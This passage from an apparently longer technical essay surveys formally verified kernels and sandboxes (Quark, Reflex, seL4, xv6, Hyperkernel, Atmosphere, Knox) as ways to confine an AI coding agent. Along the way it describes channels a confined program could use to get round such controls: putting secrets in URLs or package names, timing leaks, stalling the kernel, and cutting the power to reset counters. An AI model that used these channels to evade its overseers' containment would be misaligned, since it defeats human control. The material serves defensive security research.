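Two further theorems limit what can influence the kernel. The kernel's state consists of the selected tab, the list of tabs and the list of cookie processes, and it changes only when the user presses one of the control keys that open or switch tabs. The response to any request depends only on that request and this state:

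if state(tr1) = state(tr2) and step(tr1, req, rsp), then step(tr2, req, rsp).

Together they mean that nothing a web page sends can change how the kernel treats later requests.

Tab noninterference is the most ambitious of the theorems. It compares two correct traces, tr1 and tr2, which may have almost nothing in common. They can contain different tabs, from different domains, doing different things. The theorem takes a request req that the same tab t makes after each of them:

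if step(tr1, req, rsp1) and step(tr2, req, rsp2), then rsp1 ≈ rsp2.

The symbol ≈ means that the responses are equal, or that both forward the same message to the cookie process for t's domain. Tab t could be the only tab in one of the two traces, so the kernel responds to a tab exactly as it would if the others did not exist.

The theorem applies only when the user has selected t at the end of both traces or of neither. It would be false without this condition, because the kernel displays only the selected tab's picture. A tab may therefore be able to learn whether the user has selected it. Conditions in a noninterference theorem often permit disclosures like this one, so a reviewer can treat them as a list of what the kernel is allowed to reveal.

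The responses are always equal, even though the same web address can return a different page each time, because Jang and colleagues treat such outside results as part of the request. The theorem therefore rules out only interference through the kernel. Two tabs can still influence each other through a server they both contact.

Together, these theorems still don't replace the response rules, because none of them covers what happens when the user types a letter. A specification that had the kernel send every letter to every open tab would satisfy them all, but it would give the user's bank password to any open hostile page. Quark's kernel sends letters only to the selected tab, but a reviewer has to read the response rules to confirm that.

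### Trace properties and liveness

The theorems about sockets, cookies and the address bar are trace properties. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define a trace property as a set P of traces. A system that can produce the set of traces T satisfies the property if

T ⊆ P.

One can check this by considering each trace separately. One of their examples, which would suit a coding agent, is a rule that the system may not write to the network after reading from a file.

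That rule is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. If a system breaks a safety property, a finite piece of one trace is enough to show it. The usual proof uses an invariant, as in Quark. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite trace can refute it, because the good thing might still happen later. Proving one usually means finding a quantity that shrinks as the system runs and cannot shrink forever. Clarkson and Schneider recall the standard result that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

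Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A Temporal Logic of Security*, write access control and guaranteed service as formulas, which in slightly simplified form are:

always (request → (has right ↔ permitted))

always (request → eventually response)

The double arrow in the access control formula requires the kernel to grant legitimate requests as well as refuse the others. With a single arrow, from "permitted" to "has right", a kernel that refused everything would satisfy the formula. Quark's specification likewise requires a socket when the check succeeds and an error when it fails.

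However, Quark has no theorem like the formula for guaranteed service. The empty trace is correct, so a kernel that started up and never responded to anything would satisfy every theorem above. This may also be a practical problem. Quark's kernel handles one request at a time and reads each message in three parts: a one-byte tag, a four-byte length and the content. A hostile tab might be able to leave the kernel waiting by sending only the tag. That would only be a nuisance in a browser, but it would be more serious if a kernel for AI agents also had to carry the user's order to stop.

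### Integrity and noninterference

Some integrity properties, such as the theorem about setting cookies, are trace properties. Others concern influence in general, and noninterference is better for specifying these.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference with a definition based on deleting commands. Let w be a sequence of commands from all the users of a system, and let see(u, w) be what user u observes after the system has carried them out. For a group of users G, let w − G be the same sequence without the commands that came from G. Then G does not interfere with u if, for every sequence w,

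see(u, w) = see(u, w − G).

This gives confidentiality when G holds the secrets and u is untrusted, because nothing G does affects what u can observe. The same formula gives integrity when G is untrusted and u is the user to protect.

Noninterference is not a trace property, as a system with one secret bit and one output bit shows. A system that always outputs 0 is secure, so a trace property for secrecy would have to allow the traces (secret 0, output 0) and (secret 1, output 0). A system that always outputs 1 is also secure, so the property would have to allow (secret 0, output 1) and (secret 1, output 1) too. The property would then allow every possible trace, so a system that outputs the secret itself would pass.

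As with the signing key, one can see the leak only by comparing two runs. *Hypercontracts* (2021) classes noninterference as "2-safety" because refuting it takes two traces. Clarkson and Schneider call properties of whole sets of traces "hyperproperties".

Adding detail to an abstract specification can therefore destroy secrecy, even though it preserves all trace properties. Refinement only requires that every behaviour of the detailed system is also a behaviour of the abstract one. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among them. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system seems to reveal nothing, but a program that always outputs the secret is a valid refinement of it.

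One remedy is to use a stricter definition, chosen so that if a system meets it, every refinement of that system does too. Koleini and colleagues describe observational determinism, which requires that if two runs look the same to the untrusted observer at the start, they continue to look the same. The system that chooses among 0, 1 and the secret fails this test.

### Why access control does not give confidentiality

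Access control determines who may open or read something, but information can still escape in two ways. One is through the kernel's responses. For example, a version of Quark could refuse new sockets to every tab while the user's banking tab was busy. It would never hand out a socket or a cookie against the rules, but any tab could find out when the user was banking by asking for a socket and being refused. The theorems about sockets and cookies would still hold, but tab noninterference would fail because the kernel's response to one tab would depend on another.

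A program that is allowed to read information can also leak it. Despite its name, Quark's cookie confidentiality theorem is about access control. It guarantees that the kernel gives a domain's cookies only to tabs of that domain, but a compromised tab can still pass on the cookies it has received. The tab can open sockets only to its own domain and any extra domains on the hand-written list, but it can use the GetURL request to fetch a page from any site. If it requests an address such as attacker.example/?c= followed by the cookie, the attacker's server receives the cookie as part of an ordinary request.

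Jang and colleagues acknowledge this leak and compare it to a timing leak. The comparison seems to understate the problem, since an address can carry a whole cookie at once and the attacker needs no careful measurements. The kernel attaches no cookies to GetURL requests and returns only the body of the response, so a tab can't use them to read another site's private pages. But a request also sends information out, and Quark's rule restricts only what comes back.

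A kernel for the coding agent would have the same problem with any request that contains free text. If the agent can ask for a package by any name, it can put a secret in the name. If it must choose from a fixed list of 1,000 packages, each request can carry at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), though the timing of requests may add a little. A specification could include such a limit, but it can't eliminate the leak as long as the agent has a choice.

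### Tabs as the protected unit

Every theorem about Quark treats a tab as a single party, but web pages often contain frames, which are smaller pages from other sites, such as advertisements or embedded maps. A hostile frame that takes over its tab can read the main page's cookies and send them away with GetURL. No theorem rules this out, because the kernel treats it as the tab using its own cookies.

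Choosing the tab also made Quark incompatible with some sites. Mashups, pages that combine content from several sites, don't work properly if a frame needs the user's login for its own site, because a tab can use only its own domain's cookies. Third-party cookies don't work for the same reason. Quark also leaves out postMessage, a standard way for pages to send each other messages, because it would violate tab noninterference. Google Maps, Amazon and Facebook still worked well.

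In other places, Quark's protection is coarser than that of ordinary browsers. All sites under one suffix share access, so a tab open on www.ucsd.edu can connect directly to cse.ucsd.edu and use its cookies. A hostile page on one university site could send requests to another in the user's name. Quark prevents this attack between sites with different suffixes.

*Language-based Security for Web Browsers* (Jang, 2014) proposes making frames the protected unit, with each page giving part of its screen area to the frames inside it. Frames could then exchange messages through the kernel in approved ways. The noninterference theorem would have to allow for these exchanges, so it would be longer and weaker. Jang's thesis also describes tab noninterference more narrowly than the original paper does, as protection against tabs with a different domain suffix. That description fits the design better,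 because two Google tabs can already communicate through their shared cookies.

The specification for the coding agent's kernel also has to define what is protected from what. If one agent session works on two clients' projects, a kernel that treats the session as a single party can't stop it from copying code from one project to the other. The person who writes the specification has to decide what counts as a separate party before anyone starts on the proof, since the parties appear in nearly every definition.

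### Load times

Jang and colleagues loaded each of the ten most popular websites ten times and compared Quark with a browser built on unmodified WebKit. Quark took 24% longer on average, with slowdowns from 5% for Blogger to 42% for Yahoo. They attribute the delay to splitting the browser into processes that communicate through the kernel.

The first working design was much slower. Passing sockets to tabs, adding the list of extra domains and caching cookies improved performance by 62% on average. The overhead was 12% at one point, but rose when Quark began to show parts of a page as they arrived. This takes more messages but lets the user start reading sooner. Quark did not become a product, and the latest download that Jang and colleagues offer dates from March 2014.

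### Reflex

Quark's noninterference proof alone needed a custom script of nearly 1,000 lines. *Automating Formal Proofs for Reactive Systems* (Ricketts, Robert and colleagues, 2014) introduces Reflex, a small language designed to remove this work for kernels that wait for a message, respond and wait again. A developer writes the kernel and its properties in Reflex, and the system searches for proofs, which Coq then checks. The team rewrote Quark's kernel in 81 lines and built kernels for a web server and for an SSH server, which gives users remote access to a computer. Reflex automatically proved all 41 properties they chose, the slowest in just under nine minutes.

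Developers write most properties as patterns over the trace. "A Enables B" means that every action matching B comes after some action matching A. The SSH kernel uses this pattern to require that the password checker approve a user before the kernel requests a terminal for that user. To prove this property, Reflex goes through every path in every message handler. Only one path requests a terminal, and it does so only if a variable records that the user has logged in. Reflex then goes through the handlers again to show that the variable can have that value only after an approval.

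The pattern could also apply to a coding agent: "the user approves release r" Enables "the kernel requests a signature for r". This allows any number of signatures after a single approval. Reflex's ImmBefore pattern instead requires the action immediately before every B to match A, so each signature would need its own approval. Both versions look reasonable in English, and a developer could easily choose the wrong one.

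For noninterference, the developer labels each component "high" or "low", and Reflex tries to prove that low components cannot affect high ones through the kernel. Let in(s) be the list of messages that the kernel has received from high components by the time it reaches state s, together with any outside results it used in handling them. Let out(s) be what it has sent to high components. For any two reachable states,

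if in(s1) = in(s2), then out(s1) = out(s2).

Ricketts and colleagues rejected a common alternative definition because refinement can break it. Their browser applies the property to domains instead of tabs, so two tabs of the same domain may affect each other.

The automation depends on keeping the language simple. Message handlers cannot contain loops, so Reflex can examine every path through them. It still sometimes fails to prove a true property. When Ricketts and colleagues first tried Reflex on the web server, which they had kept aside as a test, it failed to prove three properties. One failure came from a bug in Reflex. The other two properties were false as written, and Reflex proved them after the team corrected them.

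## Proving that the code meets the specification

Reflex finds its proofs automatically because its kernels wait for one message, handle it without loops and then wait again. A kernel that manages memory, files and several processor cores is much harder to verify because its code follows pointers and searches tables, and an interrupt can arrive halfway through an operation. The correctness proofs for seL4 and xv6 cover such code in full detail. Two other kernels, Hyperkernel and Atmosphere, were designed so that an automatic solver could do most of the proving.

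### Refinement in seL4

seL4 is a microkernel with about 10,000 lines of verified C code. Its central theorem is that the code refines an abstract specification of the kernel's system calls:

behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

The code therefore does nothing that the specification forbids. Nobody could compare infinitely many behaviours one by one, so the proof compares single steps. It uses a relation R(a, c), which holds when the memory and registers in the concrete state c represent the abstract state a. For instance, a might contain a list of waiting threads, and c the pointers that link those threads in memory. The condition to prove is:

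if R(a, c) and the code can go from c to c′, then the specification can go from a to some a′ with R(a′, c′).

If the starting states correspond too, and related states look the same from outside, then by induction every run of the code matches a run of the specification. The proof also needs invariants, such as that every pointer in the list leads to a thread that still exists. Otherwise the code might follow a stale pointer and reach a state that corresponds to no state in the specification.

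Going from a mathematical description to machine code in one step would be too difficult, so the seL4 project uses four levels. One can compare them by looking at how the kernel revokes a capability, which also deletes every capability derived from it:

- The abstract specification has a table of which capability came from which, and revocation deletes all the descendants of one entry.
- The executable model, which began as a program in the language Haskell, keeps capabilities in a linked list and deletes the descendants one at a time.
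- The C code packs the list's pointers into a few words of memory along with other data.
- The binary contains the processor instructions that the compiler produced from the C code.

Both refinement proofs are in Isabelle, the first mostly about algorithms and the second mostly about pointers and memory. The proof down to the C code was complete in 2009, according to *The seL4 verification project*, an overview by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4.

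Even if the C code is proved correct, the compiler can introduce errors. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, points out that GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs. It may also give ambiguous parts of the C language a different meaning from the one used in the proof. For some configurations, an automatic tool therefore checks the compiled binary against the C code. Trustworthy Systems says this works at moderate optimisation levels. Since the C code refines the abstract specification, the binary in those configurations does too.

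The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, developers found defects in unverified parts, including the multicore version and the code that starts the kernel. This is good evidence that the proof reduced defects, since the same project produced both kinds of code.

### seL4's security proofs and their status in 2026

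As with Quark, the specification could itself be insecure, so the seL4 project also proved that the specification guarantees integrity and confidentiality. Heiser notes that these theorems also apply to the code because of the proof of functional correctness.

Refinement can fail to preserve secrecy, so the confidentiality proof needs a specification that leaves the code no choice that could reveal a secret. For example, if the specification let the scheduler run any ready thread, code that chose the thread according to a secret bit would still meet the specification.

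The theorems also depend on how the developer sets up the system. If the coding agent had a capability to write to the signing service's memory, seL4 would correctly allow the write. For some configurations, the project provides a verified program that reads a description of which capabilities each program should have and sets up the system to match.

seL4's confidentiality theorem applies between domains, which are groups of threads that take turns on the processor, and not between arbitrary threads. Until 2026, the proof required a schedule of turns that the developer compiled into the kernel. Each domain kept the same time slots for as long as the system ran, so no domain could signal to another by giving up its time early. But this was inconvenient. A virtual machine may need a long slot while it starts, and every other domain then had to wait through that slot for the rest of the system's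 life.

In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that does much of the seL4 verification, announced that it had implemented and verified a more flexible arrangement that lets a system load new schedules while it runs, with long slots during start-up and shorter ones afterwards. This does not extend the confidentiality proof to every timing leak. According to Trustworthy Systems, that proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not timing channels.

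Someone who wants to rely on seL4 has to check which proofs exist for their processor and configuration. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the full set for a 32-bit Arm board, including proofs of functional correctness and confidentiality and proofs covering the binary and system set-up. On 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof in August 2026, having already proved functional correctness and integrity. According to Barry (2026), who works at Proofcraft, one difficulty was that some data, including floating-point numbers and the state of virtual processors, stays in the processor's registers when the kernel switches programs. The proof had to show that the next program could not learn anything from this data.

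Another version of seL4 supports mixed-criticality systems, in which critical and less critical programs share a processor. It would suit a machine where a coding agent must not take processor time from a more important program. Proofcraft completed the first functional correctness proof for this version in June 2026, on RISC-V, and plans to port the proof to 64-bit Arm. The company has not announced security proofs for this version, so developers who want both its scheduling and proven confidentiality will have to wait.

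### Separation logic and xv6

The verified versions of seL4 run on one processor core and mostly finish one kernel operation before handling an interrupt. xv6 runs on several cores and accepts interrupts while executing kernel code. Directly comparing its steps with a specification would mean considering every order in which the cores, interrupts and devices could act.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich, the MIT researchers who verified xv6, describe a different approach in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Separation logic keeps track of who owns each piece of memory. Its basic assertion is

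a ↦ v,

which means that address a holds the value v and that nobody else may use that address. A proof about some code can read or write an address only if it owns the assertion for it. The symbol ∗ joins assertions about separate resources, so two cores cannot both own the same address.

Suppose two cores each add 1 to a counter that holds 5. Each core loads the number, adds 1 and stores the result. If both load 5 before either stores its result, the counter ends at 6 instead of 7. xv6 prevents this with a lock, which is a word in memory that holds 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core has it. In simplified form, the invariant for a lock at address l is that there is always a value v such that

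l ↦ v ∗ ((v = 0 ∗ P) ∨ v = 1).

Here P is ownership of the counter, and ∨ means "or". While the lock is free, the invariant owns the counter. To take the lock, a core swaps 1 into the word with a single instruction. If the old value was 0, the core's proof receives P and can treat the counter as private until the core releases the lock and gives P back. If the old value was 1, the proof receives nothing and the core tries again. A function that changed the counter without taking the lock could not be verified, because it would never own the counter.

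A proof about one function can leave out the other cores and include only the resources that the function uses. A final theorem combines these proofs into a result about the whole machine that holds for every order of events. The main statements that follow from this theorem contain no separation logic, so a reviewer can read them as claims about the file system or about what appears on the console. For example, if the user types "echo hello world", xv6 can respond only with "hello world" or one of a list of error messages.

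Devices have to follow the same ownership rules. A disk controller writes directly to memory while the processor does other work, so it could overwrite data that the kernel is using. Kaashoek and Zeldovich model the controller as another component running alongside the cores. When the kernel submits a request, ownership of the memory buffer passes to the controller until the request is complete. They had to prove that both the kernel's driver and the model of the controller follow this rule.

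### Proving the compiled kernel

The xv6 theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, which contains 8,725 instructions. Each kind of instruction has a rule that lists the resources a proof needs before the instruction runs and the resources available afterwards. The proof doesn't refer to the meaning of C, so nobody needs to trust the compiler.

This means that the proof has to justify whatever the compiler did. At one point, xv6 needs the position of an entry in a table whose entries take up 360 bytes each. The obvious method is to divide the distance from the start of the table, d, by 360. GCC avoids this slow division. Since 360 = 8 × 45, it shifts d right by three bits, which divides by 8, and then computes

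position = (d / 8) × M mod 2⁶⁴, where 45 × M ≡ 1 mod 2⁶⁴.

Multiplying by M cancels the factor of 45, and the result is exact because d is always a multiple of 360. The xv6 proof includes a proof that this trick is correct. Verifying the binary has a disadvantage, which is that a small change to the source code can move addresses throughout the kernel, and the affected proofs then need repairs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich left those repairs to AI agents.

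### Arbitrary user code

The kernel also has to keep working correctly whatever program it runs. To prove this, Kaashoek and Zeldovich define an invariant describing the machine while a user program runs. Under this invariant, the processor is at its least privileged level, and its page table, which translates the program's addresses, leads only to the program's own memory. If the program makes a system call or causes an error, the processor jumps to the kernel's handler. The program's instructions, its data and most of the registers can contain anything.

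The proof then considers one processor cycle. It shows that, whichever instruction the program runs, either the invariant still holds or the processor has jumped to the kernel's handler, which has its own proof. By induction, the program can run for any number of cycles without corrupting the kernel's memory or entering the kernel except through the handler. The invariant owns all of the program's memory and the kernel's proofs own the kernel's data, so ownership rules out any overlap between the two.

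While going through every instruction, Kaashoek and Zeldovich also unexpectedly found that RISC-V has an instruction that lets user programs put the core to sleep. Their first version of the invariant required the core to be awake. Sleeping is safe because the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel, so they changed the invariant to allow it.

This result proves the "for every untrusted program P" part of the general theorem from the first section, for a detailed model of a real processor design. It concerns the kernel's safety and covers little of what a program may do with files.

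### The rules for file descriptors

The xv6 specification has a rule for each system call that operates on files. These rules treat a file descriptor as something a program owns, along with a record of which file is open and whether the program may read or write it.

The dup call makes a second descriptor for the same open file. Its rule requires the caller to own the original descriptor. The call then either returns a new descriptor with the same record, using the lowest free number, or returns −1 and leaves everything unchanged. A program therefore can't use dup to turn read permission into write permission.

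The rule for read requires a descriptor that is open for reading and a buffer with room for n bytes. Let bs be the file's contents at one instant during the call, and let off be the current position in the file. If the call succeeds, the number of bytes it returns is

r = min(n, |bs| − off),

where |bs| is the length of the file. The first r bytes of the buffer match the file from position off onwards, and the rest of the buffer is unchanged. All the bytes come from the same instant, so the program never receives a mixture of the file before and after another program's write.

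The rule for read needs only the descriptor to identify the file, and it mentions no path or user, because the kernel resolves the path when a program opens the file. Opening a file is more complicated. The kernel looks up each part of the path in turn and locks only the directory it is searching, so other programs can change the remaining directories meanwhile. The rule for open therefore describes a separate instant for each part of the path, whereas WaVe had to assume that no other process changed the files during the lookup.

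The kernel must also not reuse its record of an open file while a descriptor still refers to it. xv6 counts the references to each record but doesn't check whether the count has become too large for its variable. If the count could wrap round to zero, the kernel might reuse the record for another file, and an old descriptor would then give access to the wrong file. The proof rules this out with a fixed supply of tokens, one for each place in each process's descriptor table. Every reference uses up a token, so the count can never exceed the supply. The tokens exist only in the proof, so they have no effect on the running kernel.

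### The sandbox command

The October 2026 revision of the xv6 proof includes a command called seccomp, which runs an unverified program with six system calls blocked: open, link, unlink, mkdir, mknod and kill. The first five would let the program open files by name or modify directories, and kill would let it end other processes. Any process the program starts has the same calls blocked.

The program can still use read and write on descriptors inherited from its parent, because a program with no input or output would be useless. The theorem is that the program cannot modify any file except through an inherited descriptor. A developer could use this for the coding agent by opening certain project files in advance and starting the agent with only those descriptors. To let the agent request other files later, the developer would need a mediating program outside the sandbox to open them on its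 behalf.

A sandboxed program can inherit more descriptors than the developer intended. It normally inherits the console, so it can print a false shell prompt and wait for the user to type. It can also leave behind a process that keeps the console open after the original program ends. The theorem about console output therefore gives no guarantee from when the user runs seccomp until the machine restarts. The kernel and its files are still protected during that time.

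Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not proved noninterference, so their proofs do not rule out leaks. Two processes that share a file descriptor also share its position in the file, so one could send a message to the other by moving the position, even if both may only read the file. The theorem about arbitrary user code also allows a program's memory to start with any contents, so it would hold even if the kernel gave the program a page that still contained another program's secrets. A separate part of the specification does require xv6 to fill certain new pages with zeros.

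They have not proved liveness either, so the theorems would hold even if the kernel stopped responding. xv6 deliberately halts when it runs out of certain resources, such as the memory entries it uses for open files, so a hostile program outside the sandbox might be able to stop the whole machine by exhausting them.

### Two bugs that the xv6 proof revealed

The project found 11 bugs in xv6, and two of them show why protecting the kernel is not enough to protect programs from each other. One involved the instruction cache, a small, fast memory where a processor keeps recently used instructions. When xv6 loaded a new program, it could reuse memory that had held another program's code. RISC-V allows the cache to keep the old instructions, so the new program could have executed parts of the earlier one. The kernel now executes an instruction that clears the old instructions from the cache before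 it returns to user code.

Tests might well have missed this bug. Developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator, and in the project's tests the bug appeared on a real RISC-V board but not on the emulator. Proving the theorem about arbitrary user code would not have revealed it either, because stale instructions also count as arbitrary code. The bug matters for the theorem about console output, which requires each program to run its own instructions.

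The other bug was in the kill system call. Each process has a number, and unused entries in the process table had the number 0. Any program allowed to use kill could ask the kernel to kill process 0, and the kernel would mark the first unused entry as killed. A process later given that entry would die as soon as it started.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed a problem with how the kernel handled kill requests with the number 0 when they wrote down what kill was supposed to do. They changed the kernel to ignore those requests. The problem did not violate the kernel's invariants, so a proof that the kernel keeps its own data consistent would have missed it.

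### Designing a kernel for a solver

Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperkernel*, also started from xv6, but they changed the kernel to make it easier to verify. Their refinement condition is simpler than the one for seL4 because each system call has exactly one result. Let spec and code be functions that take a state and the call's arguments x to the next state. The condition is:

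if s ∼ c, then spec(s, x) ∼ code(c, x).

The symbol ∼ means that the two states correspond and that the kernel's invariant holds for c. A tool follows every path through the code and turns it into a formula, and the solver Z3 then searches for a counterexample.

Following every path is practical only if each system call does a small, bounded amount of work. The usual dup doesn't meet this requirement because the kernel has to search for the lowest free descriptor, which takes longer as the table grows. In Hyperkernel, the program chooses the new descriptor and calls dup(old, new). The kernel only has to check that the old descriptor is open and the new one is free.

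Nelson and colleagues redesigned all 50 system calls and other entry points on this principle. A program that needs memory names the page it wants, and the kernel checks that this page is free. When a process ends, other programs release its pages one call at a time. Verifying the whole kernel took about 15 minutes on an eight-core machine, and increasing the maximum number of pages a hundredfold did not noticeably change that time.

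The design also avoids most of the concurrency that made xv6 difficult. Hyperkernel uses one processor core and ignores interrupts until it finishes a system call. Devices can write only to a separate region of memory, and the proof assumes that this region could contain anything. The kernel has its own address space, in which every virtual address is the same as the physical address, so the proof doesn't have to model the translation of the kernel's addresses.

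When a proof fails, the solver can often produce an example of the problem. If a programmer forgot to increase the reference count in dup, Z3 would produce an example in which a process has descriptor 1 open on a file whose count is 1. After dup(1, 0), the count is 2 in the specification but still 1 in the code. With a proof assistant, a person usually has to work out from the failed proof whether the code is wrong or the proof needs another idea.

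Nelson and colleagues also checked the specification against more general properties. One is that the reference count of every file f is correct:

count(f) = number of pairs (p, d) such that descriptor d of process p refers to f.

For each file f, count(f) must equal the number of descriptors that refer to f. Solvers are poor at counting, so the team rephrased this as a requirement that there be a way to order all the descriptors so that the first count(f) of them refer to f and the others do not. This check found a bug that the refinement proof could not have found, because the specification and the code contained the same mistake. Some system calls treated a file entry as free if its count was zero, and others if its type had a special value, but the kernel did not always update both.

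In exchange for this simplicity, Hyperkernel leaves much of an operating system unverified. The file system and the code that loads new programs are ordinary programs outside the kernel. The theorem can show that one process cannot write to another's memory, but the unverified file server controls which files the coding agent may open. The proof also doesn't cover the compiled binary. The UNSAT research group's project page, *Hyperkernel*, lists later tools that build on this verifier, including Nickel, a tool for information flow.

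### Verified Rust

Before they wrote Hyperkernel in C, Nelson and colleagues tried Rust, a language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. They gave up partly because a kernel has many entry points, and each would have had to establish ownership of the memory it used. Kernel data structures also tend to contain pointers that form loops. A process may point to its children while each child points back to its parent, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that every value has one owner.

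*Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a microkernel that avoids this problem by using Verus, a verifier for Rust. The programmer writes conditions that must hold before and after each function runs, and Verus uses a solver to check them. Verus also separates a pointer from the permission to use it. Code can copy a pointer freely, but it can follow the pointer only if the proof supplies the matching permission. These permissions serve the same purpose as a ↦ v in the xv6 proof, and they too are absent when the program runs. Parent and child processes can therefore point to each other without confusion about who owns them.

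Mars Research's Atmosphere, like seL4, keeps its kernel small by running device drivers, network software and file systems outside it. The kernel contains threads, address spaces and a simple memory manager that hands out memory in large pieces. It has about 6,000 lines of code, with an average of 3.32 lines of proof for each. Verification takes less than 20 seconds on a laptop, so a programmer can check every change while writing it. By comparison, a full check of the xv6 proof took 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, though that proof covers far more, including the file system and the compiled binary.

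### Choosing a method

An existing kernel in which several cores share data needs something like the separation logic that Kaashoek and Zeldovich used, because its design is already fixed and a solver alone is unlikely to verify it. If a new kernel can handle one request at a time, its developers should probably use a solver and design the system calls to suit it. Detailed refinement proofs like seL4's are most worthwhile for a small kernel that many systems will use for years. seL4 also has the strongest confidentiality results of the four kernels.

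The mediating kernel for the coding agent is new and handles only a few kinds of request, so Verus or a similar tool seems a good choice. The developers could follow Hyperkernel and let the agent choose its own descriptor numbers. They could also give the kernel sole control of the project's files while the agent is working, so that it doesn't have to search directories that other programs may be changing. Package downloads are harder to handle. If the kernel waits for a download to finish, it can't respond to anything else, including an order to stop the agent. If it handles other requests in the meantime, the proof has to cover some of the concurrency that the design was supposed to avoid.

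This mediating kernel would probably run as a program on top of seL4 or another verified kernel, so its proof could assume only what the lower kernel's specification guarantees about system calls. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved the shell and several small programs on xv6 using the system-call specifications, without changing the kernel's proof. They then combined the results to obtain the theorem about console output.

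## Letting a program use a key without learning it

When the coding agent opens a project file, it receives the file's contents, which it needs for its work. For a signed release, it needs only the signature, so the kernel can keep the key and do the signing itself.

A leaked key does lasting damage because anyone with a copy can create signatures on another computer, where no kernel checks the request, and nobody can recall the copy. The owner has to replace the key and get everyone who trusts the old one to stop. The same applies to the API keys that programs send to online services to identify themselves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) classes these as bearer secrets, meaning that anyone who has one can use it, so the service can't distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one.

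### A kernel that signs three payments

Suppose a kernel holds a key k for signing payments. An agent may obtain at most three signatures, each for a payee on a fixed list L. Besides k and L, the kernel's state contains a counter n, which starts at 0 and survives restarts. The only operation is pay(p, a), a request to pay the amount a to payee p:

- If p is not in L, or n = 3, the kernel replies "refused".
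- Otherwise it saves n + 1 as the new value of n, signs the message (n, p, a) with k, and returns the signature.

The signed message includes n so that the bank can reject a second copy of the same payment. Let s(tr) be the number of signatures that the kernel has released in the trace tr. There are two invariants:

s(tr) ≤ n ≤ 3

every signature in tr is for a payee in L.

Both hold at the start, when n and s(tr) are 0. Suppose they hold before some request. If the kernel refuses, n and s(tr) stay the same. If it grants the request, then p is in L and n was at most 2, so the new n is at most 3. Both n and s(tr) grow by 1, so s(tr) ≤ n still holds. By induction, the limit holds for any sequence of requests from any program.

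The kernel must save the counter before it releases the signature, in case the power fails. If it fails between the two steps, n grows but s(tr) does not, so the agent loses one of its three signatures. A kernel that signed first and counted afterwards would break the invariant, and an attacker who could cut the power at the right moment could collect any number of signatures. The proof also assumes that nobody can restore an old value of n. If the counter were in a virtual machine's disk image, restoring yesterday's image would return it to yesterday's value.

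### How the key could still leak

The invariants concern only the signatures that the kernel releases. Suppose a programmer leaves in debugging code that adds the kernel's internal state, including the key k, to the error message for every refusal. The agent asks to pay someone who is not on the list, reads the key in the error message and signs as many payments as it likes itself. The trace contains one refusal and no signatures, so both invariants still hold.

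Even if a stricter specification fixed the exact text of each reply, the key could still leak through timing. A simple signing routine might do an extra step for every 1 in the binary form of the key, so the delay before each reply would reveal something about the key. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) gives examples of timing leaks at several levels. A compiler can introduce a branch that depends on a secret into code written to avoid one, and some processors take longer to multiply certain numbers.

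Ordinary noninterference can't exclude these leaks, because it requires the kernel's output to be the same for every key, and different keys produce different signatures. It is hard to exempt only the signatures, because an attacker who controls the computer connected to a signing device observes only voltages on the device's output wires, and the signature, error messages and timing are all observed through those same wires. The security definition has to allow whatever the signature reveals and nothing else.

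### Information-preserving refinement

*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) introduced a definition of what it means to let a program use a key without learning it. A hardware security module is a separate device that holds secrets and performs a few operations with them. Certificate authorities, for example, use one to sign certificates. The definition compares two worlds, and in each a user can either call the operations properly or send arbitrary signals.

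The real world contains the device and a driver. The driver is a program that describes how an honest computer turns an operation such as pay(p, a) into signals on the wires. An attacker can ignore the driver, set the input wires to any values and read the output wires at every clock cycle.

The ideal world contains only the specification, which performs each operation in one step and has no wires or timing. An honest user calls it directly. For the attacker, a program called the emulator produces signals that imitate the device. It can call the specification's operations, but it can't read the specification's internal state, so it has no access to the key. The device is an information-preserving refinement of the specification if

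there is an emulator e such that real(device, driver) ≈ ideal(specification, e).

Here ≈ means that every sequence of inputs, including those that switch between proper operations and raw signals, produces the same outputs in both worlds. If such an emulator exists, an attacker with the real device learns only what they could have learned by running the emulator and calling the specification's operations.

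In the payment example, the specification returns "refused" for a request to pay someone who is not on the list, whether it holds key k₁ or key k₂. The emulator therefore receives the same information in both cases and must send the same signals at the same times. If the device's refusal contains the key, or comes later for k₁ than for k₂, no emulator can match the device in both cases, so the proof must fail.

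The emulator must also be efficient. Otherwise it could request one signature, find the key by trying every possibility, and then imitate a device that leaks it. Athalye and colleagues checked this condition by reading the emulators' code. An efficient emulator can get only three signatures from the specification and has no practical way to forge a fourth, so the limit of three also applies to the device.

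### Knox

Knox, the framework from Athalye and colleagues' 2022 paper, treats a device as one circuit, with its software as the initial contents of a memory chip. It follows the circuit cycle by cycle, using symbols for unknown values, and a solver checks the outputs against the emulator's. The emulators in the case studies run a second copy of the circuit with dummy secrets. When the copy reaches the point of decision, the emulator calls the specification and inserts the answer into the copy.

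One of the three devices the team verified stores a secret and releases it to anyone who enters the right PIN, with a limit of ten wrong guesses. An early version had a subtle flaw. It added 1 to a saved count after a wrong guess and reset the count to zero after a right one, but the compiler had arranged the code in a way that made the reset happen slightly sooner than the addition. If an attacker entered a guess and cut the power between those two moments, a wrong guess was not counted, but the right one still reset the count. By trying every PIN this way, the attacker could restore the full ten guesses as often as they liked.

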